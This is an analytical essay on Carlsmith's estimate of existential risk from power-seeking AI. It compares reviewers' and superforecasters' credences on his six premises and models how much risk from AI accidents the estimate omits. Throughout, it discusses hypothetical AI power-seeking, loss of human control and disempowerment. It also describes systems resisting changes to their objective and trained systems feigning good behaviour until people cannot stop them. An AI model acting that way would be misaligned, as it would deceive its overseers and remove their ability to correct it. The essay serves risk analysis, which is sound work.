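Several writers count more than power-seeking when they discuss AI catastrophes, but many of their scenarios are not accidents caused by reckless agents. Hendrycks and colleagues divide the risks into malicious use, competitive pressure, organisational accidents and "rogue AIs", systems that people can't control. The rogue category includes power-seeking, deception, shifting goals and "proxy gaming", in which a system pursues a flawed objective to an extreme.

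Their examples of organisational accidents are the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. An AI company could leak a dangerous model by accident, let someone steal it, neglect safety research or silence employees who raise concerns. In most of these cases the company is the careless party. If a leaked model was an APS system and went on to seek power, the resulting catastrophe would fall within the risk Carlsmith is trying to estimate. The automated war they describe is closer to the accidents at issue here, if the weapons are capable agents that misjudge an attack or disregard its consequences.

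Hendrycks and colleagues also make an argument about human recklessness that applies well to AI agents. Suppose several research groups could each release an AI system with dangerous biological abilities. If only one group thinks the benefits outweigh the risks, that group can still release it, so the least cautious group decides for everyone. The same would be true of a thousand agents that could each run a dangerous experiment, even if the average agent was careful.

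None of the three historical disasters came close to ending civilisation, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that every accident on their list would end it. They treat existential risks as a subset of the catastrophes they discuss, defined as those from which humanity could not recover. Their work is a good reason to take accidents seriously, but anyone adding accidents to Carlsmith's estimate still has to explain how one would leave humanity unable to recover.

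*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) comes closer to making this case. It warns that technical failures or cut corners could lead to an irreversible loss of human control over AI agents, and it notes that nobody has shown such scenarios to be impossible, which is a much weaker claim than that they are likely. The danger it describes overlaps heavily with Carlsmith's, because it expects agents with harmless-looking goals to develop self-preservation and power-seeking as means to those goals. Even if developers cause the catastrophe by accident, it involves power-seeking once their agents try to keep control.

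*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that bears more directly on agents that disregard harm. Human preferances are too complicated to write down in full, so AI systems work with objectives that are at least slightly wrong. This is usually harmless, and people can usually change the objective when it isn't. But the paper sets out conditions under which a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes will provably cause a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, simple or even random behaviour is safe.

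Marklund and colleagues state this result in terms of objectives and capability, so on its face it applies whether or not the system seeks power. It doesn't support worries about honest mistakes, though, because they attribute the danger to extraordinary competence. The result also depends on the objective staying fixed. If people can still change the objective, they may be able to prevent the catastrophe. If the system stops them from changing it, the system is seeking power and Carlsmith counts it. That leaves the cases in which people could have changed the objective but didn't do so in time. Marklund and colleagues suggest limiting the system's capabilities instead, and they argue that the right limit would avoid catastrophe and still produce valuable results.

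The first half of *What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a catastrophe that happens without an accident. Machine learning makes society much better at reaching goals that people can measure quickly, but not at reaching the ones they really care about. Reducing the number of reported crimes is easier than preventing crime, and persuading someone is easier than helping them find out what is true. Police forces end up hiding their failures and suppressing complaints, while companies manipulate their customers. People correct these problems for a while, until the system becomes too complicated for them to understand. People may be getting richer the entire time, and they may never all agree that something has gone wrong. Eventually human intentions no longer have much effect on where society is going.

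No single reckless act causes this gradual decline, but it may still involve power-seeking. In a later remark that a reader quoted under the essay, Christiano says he considers the catastrophic versions of this story to be a kind of misaligned power-seeking, which he thinks is the main way the problem becomes locked in. Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied to the essay that the halfway state would be unstable. He argued that people whose AI systems were fairly well aligned would use them to improve alignment and reverse the damage, while people who could no longer reverse it would go on to lose nearly all control. If either of them is right, Carlsmith's estimate already covers much of this risk.

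The second half of the essay describes something more like an accident. A few automated systems fail after a local shock, which makes the shock worse and causes more systems to fail. In Christiano's version, influence-seeking systems take advantage of the breakdown, so it would count as power-seeking. One could tell the same story without them, but it would be even more vulnerable to an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo. He complained that the story didn't distinguish shocks people could recover from and those they couldn't. He asked whether AI systems would need control of armies or basic infrastructure to make the damage irreversible, and he lowered his credence in the scenario.

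Wei Dai, replying to Christiano, made a more general argument for a wider count. He wrote that AI could go badly in so many separate ways that even a broad story may not capture most of the probability. His examples include propaganda so effective that it leaves everyone more or less insane, and groups of people who settle different parts of the universe and build terrible societies that they mistake for utopias. Christiano agreed that a technology as important as AI would bring many risks, but he considered these two separate from the problem he was describing. Dai seems right about the total risk, but his examples do little to support the narrower claim about reckless agents, because neither involves an agent that disregards a hazard in order to finish a task.

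Human misuse is another large omission that has little to do with reckless agents. A program with no goals or understanding of power could still help someone take over a country, if that person did the planning and the program did the hacking or designed the propaganda. Carlsmith says in a footnote that he counts agents made up largely of people, such as countries and companies, as human, so his estimate leaves this scenario out even if the person and the program together have all the properties of an APS system. Someone who wants a figure for all existential risk from AI should add it. It should be counted separately from accidents, because making agents more careful would not stop a person who intends the harm.

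### A chain of premises for reckless agents

Someone who wanted to estimate the risk from reckless agents in Carlsmith's way would need premises something like these, each conditional on the ones before it:

1. People deploy highly capable agents with access to something that could do harm on an existential scale.
2. At least one of these agents disregards or misjudges such a hazard while carrying out a task.
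3. The safeguards around the agent fail to stop it.
4. The harm spreads or takes effect faster than people can contain it.
5. The result is permanent and drastically reduces the value of humanity's future.

The estimator would then multiply the five credences, as Carlsmith does with his six. To avoid counting any catastrophe twice, the estimator would have to leave out cases in which another system's power-seeking did the decisive damage. Each credence should cover the whole period up to 2070 rather than a single task, because the chain requires only one agent to fail badly enough.

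This chain has no premise like Carlsmith's third, about the difficulty of PS-alignment, so it could come true even if PS-alignment turned out to be easy. It doesn't require strategic awareness either. An agent that runs experiments needs to understand its laboratory, but it doesn't need to know what would happen if it gained power over people. Agents could therefore become dangerous in this way before APS systems exist.

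Some of the premises are easy to believe on their own. The pressure to use capable systems supports premise 1, at least for access to moderately dangerous things. Carlsmith offers some support for premise 2, saying that it will always be possible to construct situations in which a system makes a mistake or is deceived, with catastrophic results. This is true even of a fully aligned system, though it doesn't establish how often such situations will arise in practice.

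The premises are harder to believe together when they all concern the same hazard. People guard nuclear weapons much more closely than ordinary laboratories, so premises 1 and 3 are least plausible for the hazards that make premises 4 and 5 most plausible. An estimator who thought of everyday accidents for the early premises and the worst imaginable pathogen for the later ones would get a figure that was much too high.

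Published risk models offer limited help. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces risks from a hazard to a harmful event and its consequences. Its category of sudden loss of control includes any case in which a single AI agent competently takes actions that lead to catastrophe, whether or not it intends the result, so a reckless agent would count. But its illustrative scenario, in which a superintelligent system creates biological weapons and builds drones, sounds much more like a takeover than an accident. The paper also notes that people who discuss sudden loss of control have tended not to develop concrete scenarios and risk models. Without those, it is difficult to give premises 2 to 4 credences much better than guesses.

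Premise 5 is the weakest, because an accident could be the worst event in history and still not be an existential catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues say the Black Death killed 200 million people, which they say is equivalent to four billion today. That is about half of everyone now alive, and humanity recovered.

Power-seeking explains why the damage would last. A system that has taken control has a reason to keep it and may be able to stop people from ever getting it back. After an accident, no one is working to prevent a recovery. Carlsmith mentions that AI systems might destroy people through indifference to the things they need to survive, such as food, water, air and a habitable climate. But if a careless system were slowly ruining the air and didn't resist, people could switch it off. An accident would be permanent only if it killed everyone, killed so many people that the survivors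 died out, left behind something that kept spreading after the system was switched off, or destroyed so much that civilisation never recovered. Each of these needs its own evidence, and a high death toll isn't enough to establish any of them.

Defenders of the wider count can fairly point out that power-seeking arguments have a similar gap. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses three notions of disempowerment distinguished by the philosopher Adam Bales, and reports his view that disempowerment in many of these senses could fall well short of existential catastrophe. It adds that "power" sometimes means only the ability to achieve a range of goals, which an agent might want in order to benefit humanity. Carlsmith closes much of the gap by requiring in premise 5 that nearly all humans permanently lose control, which lets him put the probability that this would be an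 existential catastrophe at 95%. A chain for reckless agents could do the same by requiring in premise 4 that the accident kill everyone, but that would make premise 4 much less likely even as it made the chain's premise 5 almost certain.

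## What reviewers put on each premise, and why

Many people besides Carlsmith have put numbers on his six premises. Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review a draft of his report and published twelve of the reviews with his replies. The reviewers include academic philosophers such as David Thorstad and David Wallace, AI safety researchers such as Nate Soares and Neel Nanda, an anonymous software engineer and an anonymous computer scientist. Ten reviews were public before October 2022. Eli Lifland's was added that month and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023.

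Ben Garfinkel's review, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, keeps the format of Open Philanthropy's questionnaire. Open Philanthropy asked reviewers whether they found each part of the report persuasive, and what probability they gave to each premise and to an existential catastrophe by 2070 "from scenarios where all of 1-6 are true". Rough numbers were enough. Soares instead wrote free-form comments, which appeared with Carlsmith's replies as *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

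Good Judgment, a forecasting company, surveyed 21 superforecasters, whom Open Philanthropy describes as people with a strong track record of accurate predictions. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for this work. The company grew out of the Good Judgment Project, a research group that competed in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, treats the project's data as important evidence about how to forecast well. He is also one of the twelve reviewers, and his estimate of the risk is far higher than the superforecasters'.

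Ten of the 21 superforecasters had expertise in AI. In September 2022, each answered nearly the same questions as the other reviewers, working alone. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where superforecasters could debate them, and more joined. They made their final forecasts in May 2023. They also answered separate questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), including one about losing control of it.

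### The credences

Each credence in the table is conditional on the earlier premises. An asterisk marks a figure not comparable with the others in its column, and a dash means there is no figure.

| Reviewer | 1. Feasible by 2070 | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment much harder | 4. High-impact power-seeking | 5. Disempower-ment | 6. Existential catastrophe | Total | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
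| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | People can correct failures fairly easily |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | Training may remove power-seeking |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65%* | Useful warnings may never come |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% | Neglects aligned AI as a counterweight |
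| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | Should ask what lasting safety requires |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | Neglects the biases of people who deploy AI |
| Soares | 85% | – | 95%* | 95%* | – | – | >77% | Society will respond incompetently |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | High-impact failures are more avoidable |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | Weak case for instrumental convergence |
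| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% | Timelines are longer |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% | Warnings will prevent large failures |
| Anonymous 2 | >99%* | 50% | – | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1%* | <0.001% | Neglects the link with human misuse |
| Superforecasters, September 2022 (medians) | 67.5% | 85% | 50% | 30% | 13.5% | 76.5% | 0.3%* | |
| Superforecasters, May 2023 (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1%* | |

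Soares used Carlsmith's shorter, three-premise version of the argument. His 95% for the difficulty of alignment is conditional only on APS systems being feasible, and his other 95% covers premises 4 to 6 together. Kokotajlo's six credences multiply to about 44%, so his overall estimate of 65% must be a separate judgement. The second anonymous reviewer may have meant 0.99% for premise 1, not 99%, and may also have misread premise 6. The superforecasters' totals are medians of their overall answers.

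The twelve totals range from 0.00002% to more than 77%, a ratio of nearly four million to one. Five are above Carlsmith's 5% and seven are below it. Open Philanthropy did not choose the reviewers at random, so that count is weak evidence of what informed people think in general.

Reviewers who agree on the total may disagree widely on the premises. Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both arrive at about 2%. Wallace gives only a 10% chance that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, but he is nearly certain that if people build misaligned ones, some will do enormous damage. The anonymous reviewer is 90% confident that APS systems will be feasible but gives only a 10% chance of enormous damage, even if alignment proves hard. If that damage happens, the reviewer expects humanity to lose control.

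The reviewers disagree least about the incentives to build APS systems. Everyone who answered that question, except Thorstad, gave at least 50%. They disagree much more about how hard alignment will be and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

### The case for a higher figure

Soares, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks catastrophe is likely if AGI arrives in the next few decades. Most of his estimated chance of survival comes from the possibility that AGI takes longer than he expects.

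He thinks a system that reasons well enough could design microscopic machines that spread unnoticed and then kill everyone at once. A design that is 90% finished would not do 90% of the damage, so he expects the danger to grow suddenly as systems reason better. Few systems would then be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but not to kill everyone. On this view, people probably won't get a disaster that warns them in time.

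Carlsmith doubts that technology usually works this way. Early aeroplanes could fly only a few hundred feet, and their range grew over many years. He finds another of Soares's comparisons more persuasive, that 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers can achieve things that a million hours by six-year-olds cannot. He finds it plausible that making an AI model ten times larger could likewise produce a large jump in the quality of its reasoning.

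Soares does not expect society to make good use of a warning even if it gets one. He calls Covid-19 a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and predicts that it will not end gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. If governments can't stop research with few defenders and doubtful benefits, he sees little hope that they will restrain a very profitable AI industry. Carlsmith finds this example fairly compelling, but points to the strong public reaction against nuclear power after much smaller disasters. If an AI system crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people with a biological weapon, he would expect research bans and perhaps threats of war against countries that built large computing clusters. Soares grants that such an event might change minds, but he doesn't expect a system to be capable of that much harm without being capable of more.

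They also disagree about how long people will have to solve the alignment problem. Soares says people will fail at alignment if it takes longer than the time between the first team building a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one, even if it isn't extraordinarily difficult. He expects people to make poor decisions under that pressure. They might retrain a system until it stops showing plans to kill everyone, without finding out whether it still has them, or deploy a system they know is faulty because a government has already deployed a copy in a riskier way.

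Carlsmith expects researchers to have years to work with systems similar enough to the dangerous ones to teach them something useful. Developers could try these systems in limited settings, see what goes wrong and take away their access. He thinks it is misleading to imagine people pressing one big red button to deploy a system they know almost nothing about. Soares's high figure depends heavily on deployment being close to this. If capabilities grow more gradually, Soares's arguments about missing warnings and too little time both become weaker.

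Carlsmith conceded that he had been thinking about revising his credence for premise 5, because a world in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may also be one in which it can disempower everyone. This may be one reason he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Kokotajlo was similarly pessimistic about warnings. His median date for APS systems was 2030. He argued that much of the optimism about AI depends on people getting suitable warnings, and that there are many ways this could fail to happen. He doubted that society would respond adequately even if the warnings came. He put the chance of disempowerment at 95% once high-impact failures have occurred, more than twice Carlsmith's figure.

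Lifland objects to treating the task as avoiding a catastrophe. He thinks people should ask how humanity could reach a state in which misaligned APS systems are very unlikely ever to take over, much as players of a strategy board game often try to reach a position from which they can expect to win. Stopping one dangerous system, which an estimator may find easy to imagine, isn't enough if other developers can keep building more. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of deploying a system that disempowered everyone, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 65%.

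Carlsmith agrees that it matters whether people can reach a state in which nobody deploys such a system. He thinks the broader question of how to reach a good future would bring in too many other issues, including human misuse of aligned AI, disappointing outcomes that aren't catastrophes, and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland replied that one can ask which states would reliably prevent catastrophe without asking which would be best. He seems right, and the question fits within Carlsmith's subject. But his point is a reason to reconsider the credences and doesn't show an error in the multiplication.

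### Whether splitting the argument lowers the estimate

Several reviewers worried that the six-premise format itself produces a low number. Soares explains the multiple-stage fallacy with a simple calculation. If people try to look reasonably uncertain about every step, they will give each one a probability of around 50%, and an argument with *n* steps will come out at about

1/2^*n*.

Giving every premise 50% yields about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, close to their geometric mean, which Soares finds suspicious. The coincidence is weak evidence, because Carlsmith's credences range from 40% to 95% and their product is more than three times the 1.6% figure.

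Soares has a better argument, about how one step changes the probability of the next. If the first few steps of an unlikely-sounding story come true, a common cause may make the remaining steps likely too. For example, suppose there is a 25% chance that humanity is bad at handling dangerous technology, and that each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening if it is and a 20% chance if it isn't. A forecaster who doesn't know which is true should give the first step 37.5%. Using that number for all three steps gives about a 5% chance that they all happen.

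But if the first step happens, humanity is more likely to be bad at handling the technology, and the chance of the next step rises to 62%. If that step happens too, the chance of the last one is about 81%. The correct product is about 19%, nearly four times the forecaster's answer, because the forecaster didn't raise the later probabilities enough.

Carlsmith agrees that common causes matter, but he replies that some arguments do require many separate things to happen. Someone who predicts that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you has made several claims, and you should consider each of them. A good breakdown divides the argument where its claims are separate. If one factor, such as how competently society responds, connects several steps, the estimator can make it a premise. Carlsmith also thinks some of the relevant factors are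 not closely connected. For instance, the difficulty of alignment may have little to do with when APS systems become feasible.

The three-premise version offers a partial test, because both Carlsmith and Soares put numbers on it.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and financially feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| It is much harder to build practically PS-aligned ones than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 35% | 95% |
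| Deployed misaligned systems disempower humans on the scale of an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Product | 4.6% | 77% |

The shorter argument leaves a large gap between them, so the number of steps can't be the main source of their disagreement. Soares also quickly estimated all six premises at 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He took the difference from 77% as a sign that he too had failed to allow fully for the fallacy. Adding premises makes a fairly small difference for someone who is very confident about most of them.

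Carlsmith thinks three premises is close to the minimum, because reasonable people can be separately uncertain about whether AI will arrive, whether alignment will be a serious problem, and whether everyone will die as a result. In his replies to Soares, he did suggest a two-step alternative, in which a reader estimates the chance of AGI by 2070 and then the chance that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at MIRI are right about how likely doom would be after that. This avoids a long chain of premises, but mostly by having the reader judge how far to trust a particular group.

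Carlsmith had also rewritten the argument in positive terms, to offset the tendency to treat scepticism about any claim as a virtue. Soares objects that this doesn't address his concern. In the positive version, humanity survives if *any* of several things goes well, so giving each one a moderate probability makes survival look very likely. With six of them at 50% each, the chance of survival would be 98%.

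Soares thinks people should also consider an argument in which survival requires several things to all go well. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Someone trying to look reasonably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which implies a 22.5% chance of survival. He says these are not his own numbers.

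Carlsmith found Soares's example helpful but denied that humanity would certainly need all three conditions to survive. It might survive with less than 20 years, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. If humanity had even a one-in-three chance when at least one condition was missing, its overall chance of survival would rise from 22.5% to about 48%. Soares's example shows how much a conclusion can depend on whether survival or catastrophe is treated as requiring several conditions, but it doesn't establish that survival should be treated that way.

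### The case for a lower figure

Garfinkel argues in detail for a much lower estimate, 0.4%. He puts only 30% on APS systems being feasible by 2070, but he considers premise 3 the most important disagreement because he isn't convinced that serious power-seeking would be hard to prevent. If he accepted Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 and kept his other credences, his total would rise to about 1.1%. If he also accepted Carlsmith's credence for premise 1, it would rise to 2.3%.

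He accepts that most possible objectives would reward a capable planner for taking power. But developers don't choose objectives at random, and power being useful doesn't mean training will produce a system that seeks it. His simplest example is a toy car that can leave its engine off or turn it on. Turning it on gives the car many more paths, so most goals about where the car should go would favour doing so. Still, it would be easy to train the car not to start its engine by consistently giving it negative feedback for doing so. Giving the car more speeds to choose from would make starting the engine more useful without making that training any harder.

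The car doesn't plan, so Garfinkel also considers how planning would affect the danger. He imagines a gradual path from a harmless personal assistant to a system that can conquer the world, passing through assistants that made clumsy attempts at conquest, or practised manipulation and violence. To reach the end of that path, people would have to reward increasingly terrible behaviour for a long time. But he thinks planning could increase the danger, because a system might develop bad strategies in an internal simulation that its developers can't understand.

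Carlsmith replies that he is mainly worried about training that rewards good behaviour produced for bad reasons. A system trained to do science might come to want scientific knowledge above everything else. It could then work out that the best way to get more is to behave well until people can't stop it. Its developers would see good behaviour and reinforce the thinking behind it. Carlsmith says he would feel much better if he knew this would never happen. His higher credence for premise 3 therefore depends partly on the risk of deception that developers could easily miss.

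Garfinkel is also unconvinced by an analogy with human evolution. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people use contraception, so selecting for an outcome doesn't necessarily create a mind that wants that outcome. Carlsmith takes this as a warning about training AI. Garfinkel points out that violence and manipulation often helped our ancestors reproduce, whereas developers would almost never reward an AI system for murder. Even with that violent history, most people would refuse to commit a gruesome murder to get something they wanted. A system with much more consistent training might refuse more reliably.

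Carlsmith agrees that this might work and calls it one of his main sources of optimism, but he worries about whether developers can define the forbidden behaviour well enough. For example, a system that has learned not to kill people might freeze them instead. Developers also can't train it to avoid everything that resembles power-seeking, because they want it to learn and to keep working.

Garfinkel compares two sorts of technological failure. A plane can easily crash unless engineers work hard to make it safe. Someone could make a pair of trousers explode by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but no sensible way of making trousers would produce that result. He thinks it is still unclear which of these a catastrophic AI system would resemble. Carlsmith likes the comparison, and says that power-seeking looks like a natural failure if instrumental convergence is true, but that "things are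 really looking up" if it isn't.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another sceptical reviewer, gives premises 2 to 4 the same credences as Carlsmith does, but thinks people could correct failures fairly easily unless AI capabilities improve very suddenly or many systems deceive people together for a long time. He argues that different groups would have power and could use cybersecurity, control over computing hardware and help from other AI systems to make these corrections. He gives premise 6 only 50% because he thinks any systems that escaped correction would probably have values only slightly different from those people intended, and possibly better than ours.

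One reviewer complained that arguments for disempowerment tend to assume a single system that suddenly becomes far more capable than everything else. Carlsmith answered that many misaligned systems could together become more capable than people and the tools people still control, even if no single system was dominant. His case therefore depends less on sudden progress and more on the balance between aligned and misaligned systems, which Levinstein wanted the report to discuss.

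Thorstad's total of about one in five million depends mainly on his credences of 0.1% in the difficulty of alignment and 0.5% in disempowerment. These multiply to one in 200,000, and his other credences lower the total further. He wanted a stronger positive argument for instrumental convergence and doubted that humanity would permanently lose power. Those objections are worth raising, but doubts about such speculative arguments don't seem to justify so much confidence that they are wrong.

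### How the superforecasters arrived at 1%

In the final round, the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much more optimistic about the last three. Their medians for premises 1 to 3 multiply to about 42%, twice his 21%. Their medians for premises 4 to 6 were 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.5%, compared with about 25% for Carlsmith. The largest relative difference was on premise 5, where their credence was an eighth of his. They thought misaligned systems might well be built, but that people would almost always keep those systems from taking over.

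The forecasters' six medians multiply to only 0.2%, but their reported total is 1%. Good Judgment got the 1% by taking the median of the forecasters' own overall answers. The two figures can differ even if every forecaster multiplies correctly. Suppose three people consider an argument with two premises. Ann gives them 90% and 10%, Ben gives them 10% and 90%, and Cara gives them 10% each. The median for each premise is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%. But their own totals are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%.

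Some of the superforecasters' overall answers also did not match their credences for the premises. One of the AI experts gave premise 6 a credence of 10% but gave 15% to the whole argument. That is impossible if the 10% is conditional on the other premises, because all six premises can't be more likely than the sixth is given the other five. Another gave 7%, 5% and 6% to the last three premises and 5% overall, although that forecaster's six credences multiply to less than 0.01%. Both may have estimated how likely each event was to happen at all, instead of how likely it was given the earlier premises, which would make the later premises look much less probable than they should.

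In the first round, nine of the 20 people who gave a usable number for premise 6 said at least 95%, and another nine said 50% or less. They may have disagreed about the value of a future without human control, or some may have misunderstood the question. Carlsmith regards this premise as largely philosophical, so he is less inclined to defer to forecasters about it. But replacing the forecasters' final median of 40% with his 95% would raise the product of their medians only from 0.2% to 0.5%, so their lower credences for premises 4 and 5 matter more.

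Carlsmith lowered his estimate somewhat in response but did not move close to theirs. The arguments he read in their reviews hadn't persuaded him, and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people giving lower numbers. He was also unsure how much to trust superforecasters on questions decades away, where their record is less proven. Still, he said their answers and other outside evidence had made him more sceptical of his own reasoning. For example, neither investors nor academic economists seemed to expect explosive growth from AI as much as he did.

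Later evidence gives little reason to prefer superforecasters to specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a separate 2022 tournament, whose 169 participants included superforecasters and experts on particular risks. On 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, the two groups performed about equally well overall. This supports taking both groups seriously on near-term questions, but it can't show how accurate either will be about the permanent disempowerment of humanity by 2070.

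### Catastrophes without power-seeking

None of the main objections recorded for the twelve reviews concerns a reckless agent causing an existential catastrophe without seeking power. Neither Soares nor Garfinkel discusses that possibility in his full comments, though both come close.

Garfinkel's nearest example is a robot trained to avoid violence and not to use fire exits. It learns to avoid violence in general but learns to avoid only the fire exit it saw in training, so it later goes through others. He calls it a "non-violent door-user". As he intends, the robot is misaligned without seeking power, but it isn't dangerous. He uses it to cast doubt on instrumental convergence, not to suggest that Carlsmith has left out a source of risk.

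He comes closer when he asks what a trillion dollars of damage in premise 4 would look like. His examples include a financial crash, a costly policy and a pandemic caused by a laboratory leak. An AI system could cause any of these by accident. But he mentions them to show that premise 4 is hard to picture, and he would prefer to skip it and estimate disempowerment directly.

Soares says he gives some extra probability to catastrophes that don't quite satisfy all the premises. When Carlsmith asked which catastrophes he had in mind, Soares mostly described the accidental deployment of misaligned systems that didn't look attractive to deploy, along with a general category of "weird and surprising violations" of Carlsmith's conditions. That category could include a catastrophe without power-seeking, but Soares doesn't mention one.

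Levinstein raised the possibility that people might give AI systems power voluntarily, and the second anonymous reviewer said the report neglected connections between misaligned AI and human misuse. Both describe routes to catastrophe that Carlsmith's premises cover poorly, but neither concerns agents that ignore or misjudge a hazard.

The reviewers' silence is weak evidence that they considered such accidents unimportant. Their task in the questionnaire was to assess an argument about power-seeking and estimate the chance that all of its premises were true. When Carlsmith invited another critic to name scenarios his premises missed, he asked only for those driven by misaligned, power-seeking AI. A reader who replied to his announcement of the draft asked for his estimate of all existential risk from AI. The reader warned that defining a category of risk narrowly makes its probability smaller,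 and that people who see only the smaller number may get a false sense of security.

Lifland is the only one of the twelve with a recorded figure for any existential catastrophe caused by AI, which he put at about 35–40%. He gave 30% to Carlsmith's six premises all being true. The additional 5 to 10 percentage points would have to cover accidents, human misuse, and power-seeking that falls outside the premises, and he did not say how he would divide them.

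## How changed premise weights alter the share of risk left out

The reviewers' credences in the six premises don't measure how likely accidents are, because the premises don't describe accidents. But if we assume a probability for accidents, we can calculate what share of the risk they would make up, and how that share changes when a reviewer's credence in a premise rises or falls. Nobody has measured the chance of such an accident, so the accident probabilities below are illustrative.

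### A formula for total risk

Let *P* be the six-premise estimate, the probability of the ending in which all six premises are true. Let *e*₁ to *e*₆ be the probabilities of the other six endings, numbered by the premise that fails first. For Carlsmith, *e*₁ is the 35% chance that APS systems are not feasible by 2070, and *e*₃ is the 31.2% chance that the first two premises hold but PS-alignment turns out not to be much harder.

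Suppose that each of those six endings has some chance, *q*₁ to *q*₆, of an existential catastrophe by 2070 that AI systems cause unintentionally and without seeking power. The total risk from unintended AI behaviour is then

*T* = *P* + *e*₁*q*₁ + *e*₂*q*₂ + *e*₃*q*₃ + *e*₄*q*₄ + *e*₅*q*₅ + *e*₆*q*₆,

and the omitted share, the fraction of this total that the six-premise estimate misses, is

*S* = (*T* − *P*) / *T*.

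This total still leaves out deliberate misuse by people and power-seeking that doesn't fit the premises.

We can't learn any of the *q* values by changing the six credences. Doing so only moves probability from one ending to another, and the six-premise calculation treats *q* as zero in all of them. Two reviewers could agree with every one of Carlsmith's credences even if one thought a fatal accident was impossible and the other gave it a 10% chance in each of the six endings. Both would report 5.1% on the questionnaire, although the second reviewer's total is about 14.6%.

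### The same chance of an accident in every ending

The simplest assumption is that *q* is the same in all six endings. Their probabilities add up to 1 − *P*, so the formula becomes

*T* = *P* + (1 − *P*) × *q*.

Suppose *q* is 1%. Carlsmith's 5.1% estimate then rises to a total of about 6.1%, and the omitted share is about 16%. The superforecasters' 1% rises to about 2%, so their estimate leaves out half of the risk. Soares's 77% rises by less than a quarter of a percentage point, and the omitted share is 0.3%.

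| Six-premise estimate | Omitted share if *q* = 0.1% | Omitted share if *q* = 1% | Omitted share if *q* = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel, 0.4% | 20% | 71% | 88% |
| Superforecasters, 1% | 9% | 50% | 75% |
| Carlsmith, 5.1% | 1.8% | 16% | 36% |
| Levinstein, 12% | 0.7% | 7% | 18% |
| Lifland, 30% | 0.2% | 2.3% | 6.5% |
| Soares, 77% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

*The values of q are illustrative; the shares are arithmetic.*

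The exclusion therefore matters most to people with low estimates. Someone who accepts Garfinkel's 0.4% and a *q* of 1% should put the total at about 1.4%, three and a half times his figure. Thorstad, whose estimate of about one in five million is an extreme case, gives a 60% chance to the ending in which APS systems are feasible but there are no strong incentives to build them. If *q* were only one in 10,000 there and zero everywhere else, accidents would add more than 250 times his estimate. An estimate as small as his helps in judging the risk from power-seeking, but it is almost no help in judging the total unless accidents are also extraordinarily unlikely.

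The omitted share reaches one half when *q* equals *P*/(1 − *P*), which is about 5.4% for Carlsmith, 1% for the superforecasters and 0.4% for Garfinkel. For Soares, the share could never reach one half, because the other endings have a combined probability of only 23% on his figures. Even if an accident were certain in all of them, the omitted share would be 23%.

Uncertainty about the risk from power-seeking also makes the omitted share uncertain, even if *q* is known exactly. With *q* fixed at 1%, the omitted share would fall from about 50% to 1.5% as the power-seeking estimate rises across Carlsmith's range of about 1% to 40%.

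A *q* of 1% can also stand for different beliefs. One person might think every ending carries a steady 1% risk. Another might think there is a 10% chance that the worrying stories about accidents are right, and that if they are, the risk is 10%. Both should use 1% in the formula, but the second person has much more to gain from finding out whether the stories are right.

*q* is unlikely to be the same in every ending. With Carlsmith's credences, more than a third of the added risk comes from the ending in which APS systems aren't feasible by 2070. Many of those worlds would have only modest AI, which seems less likely to cause a fatal accident. If *q* were zero in that ending and 1% in the other five, accidents would add 0.6 percentage points and the omitted share would fall to about 10%. Zero is probably too low, because a reckless agent can be dangerous without being an APS system.

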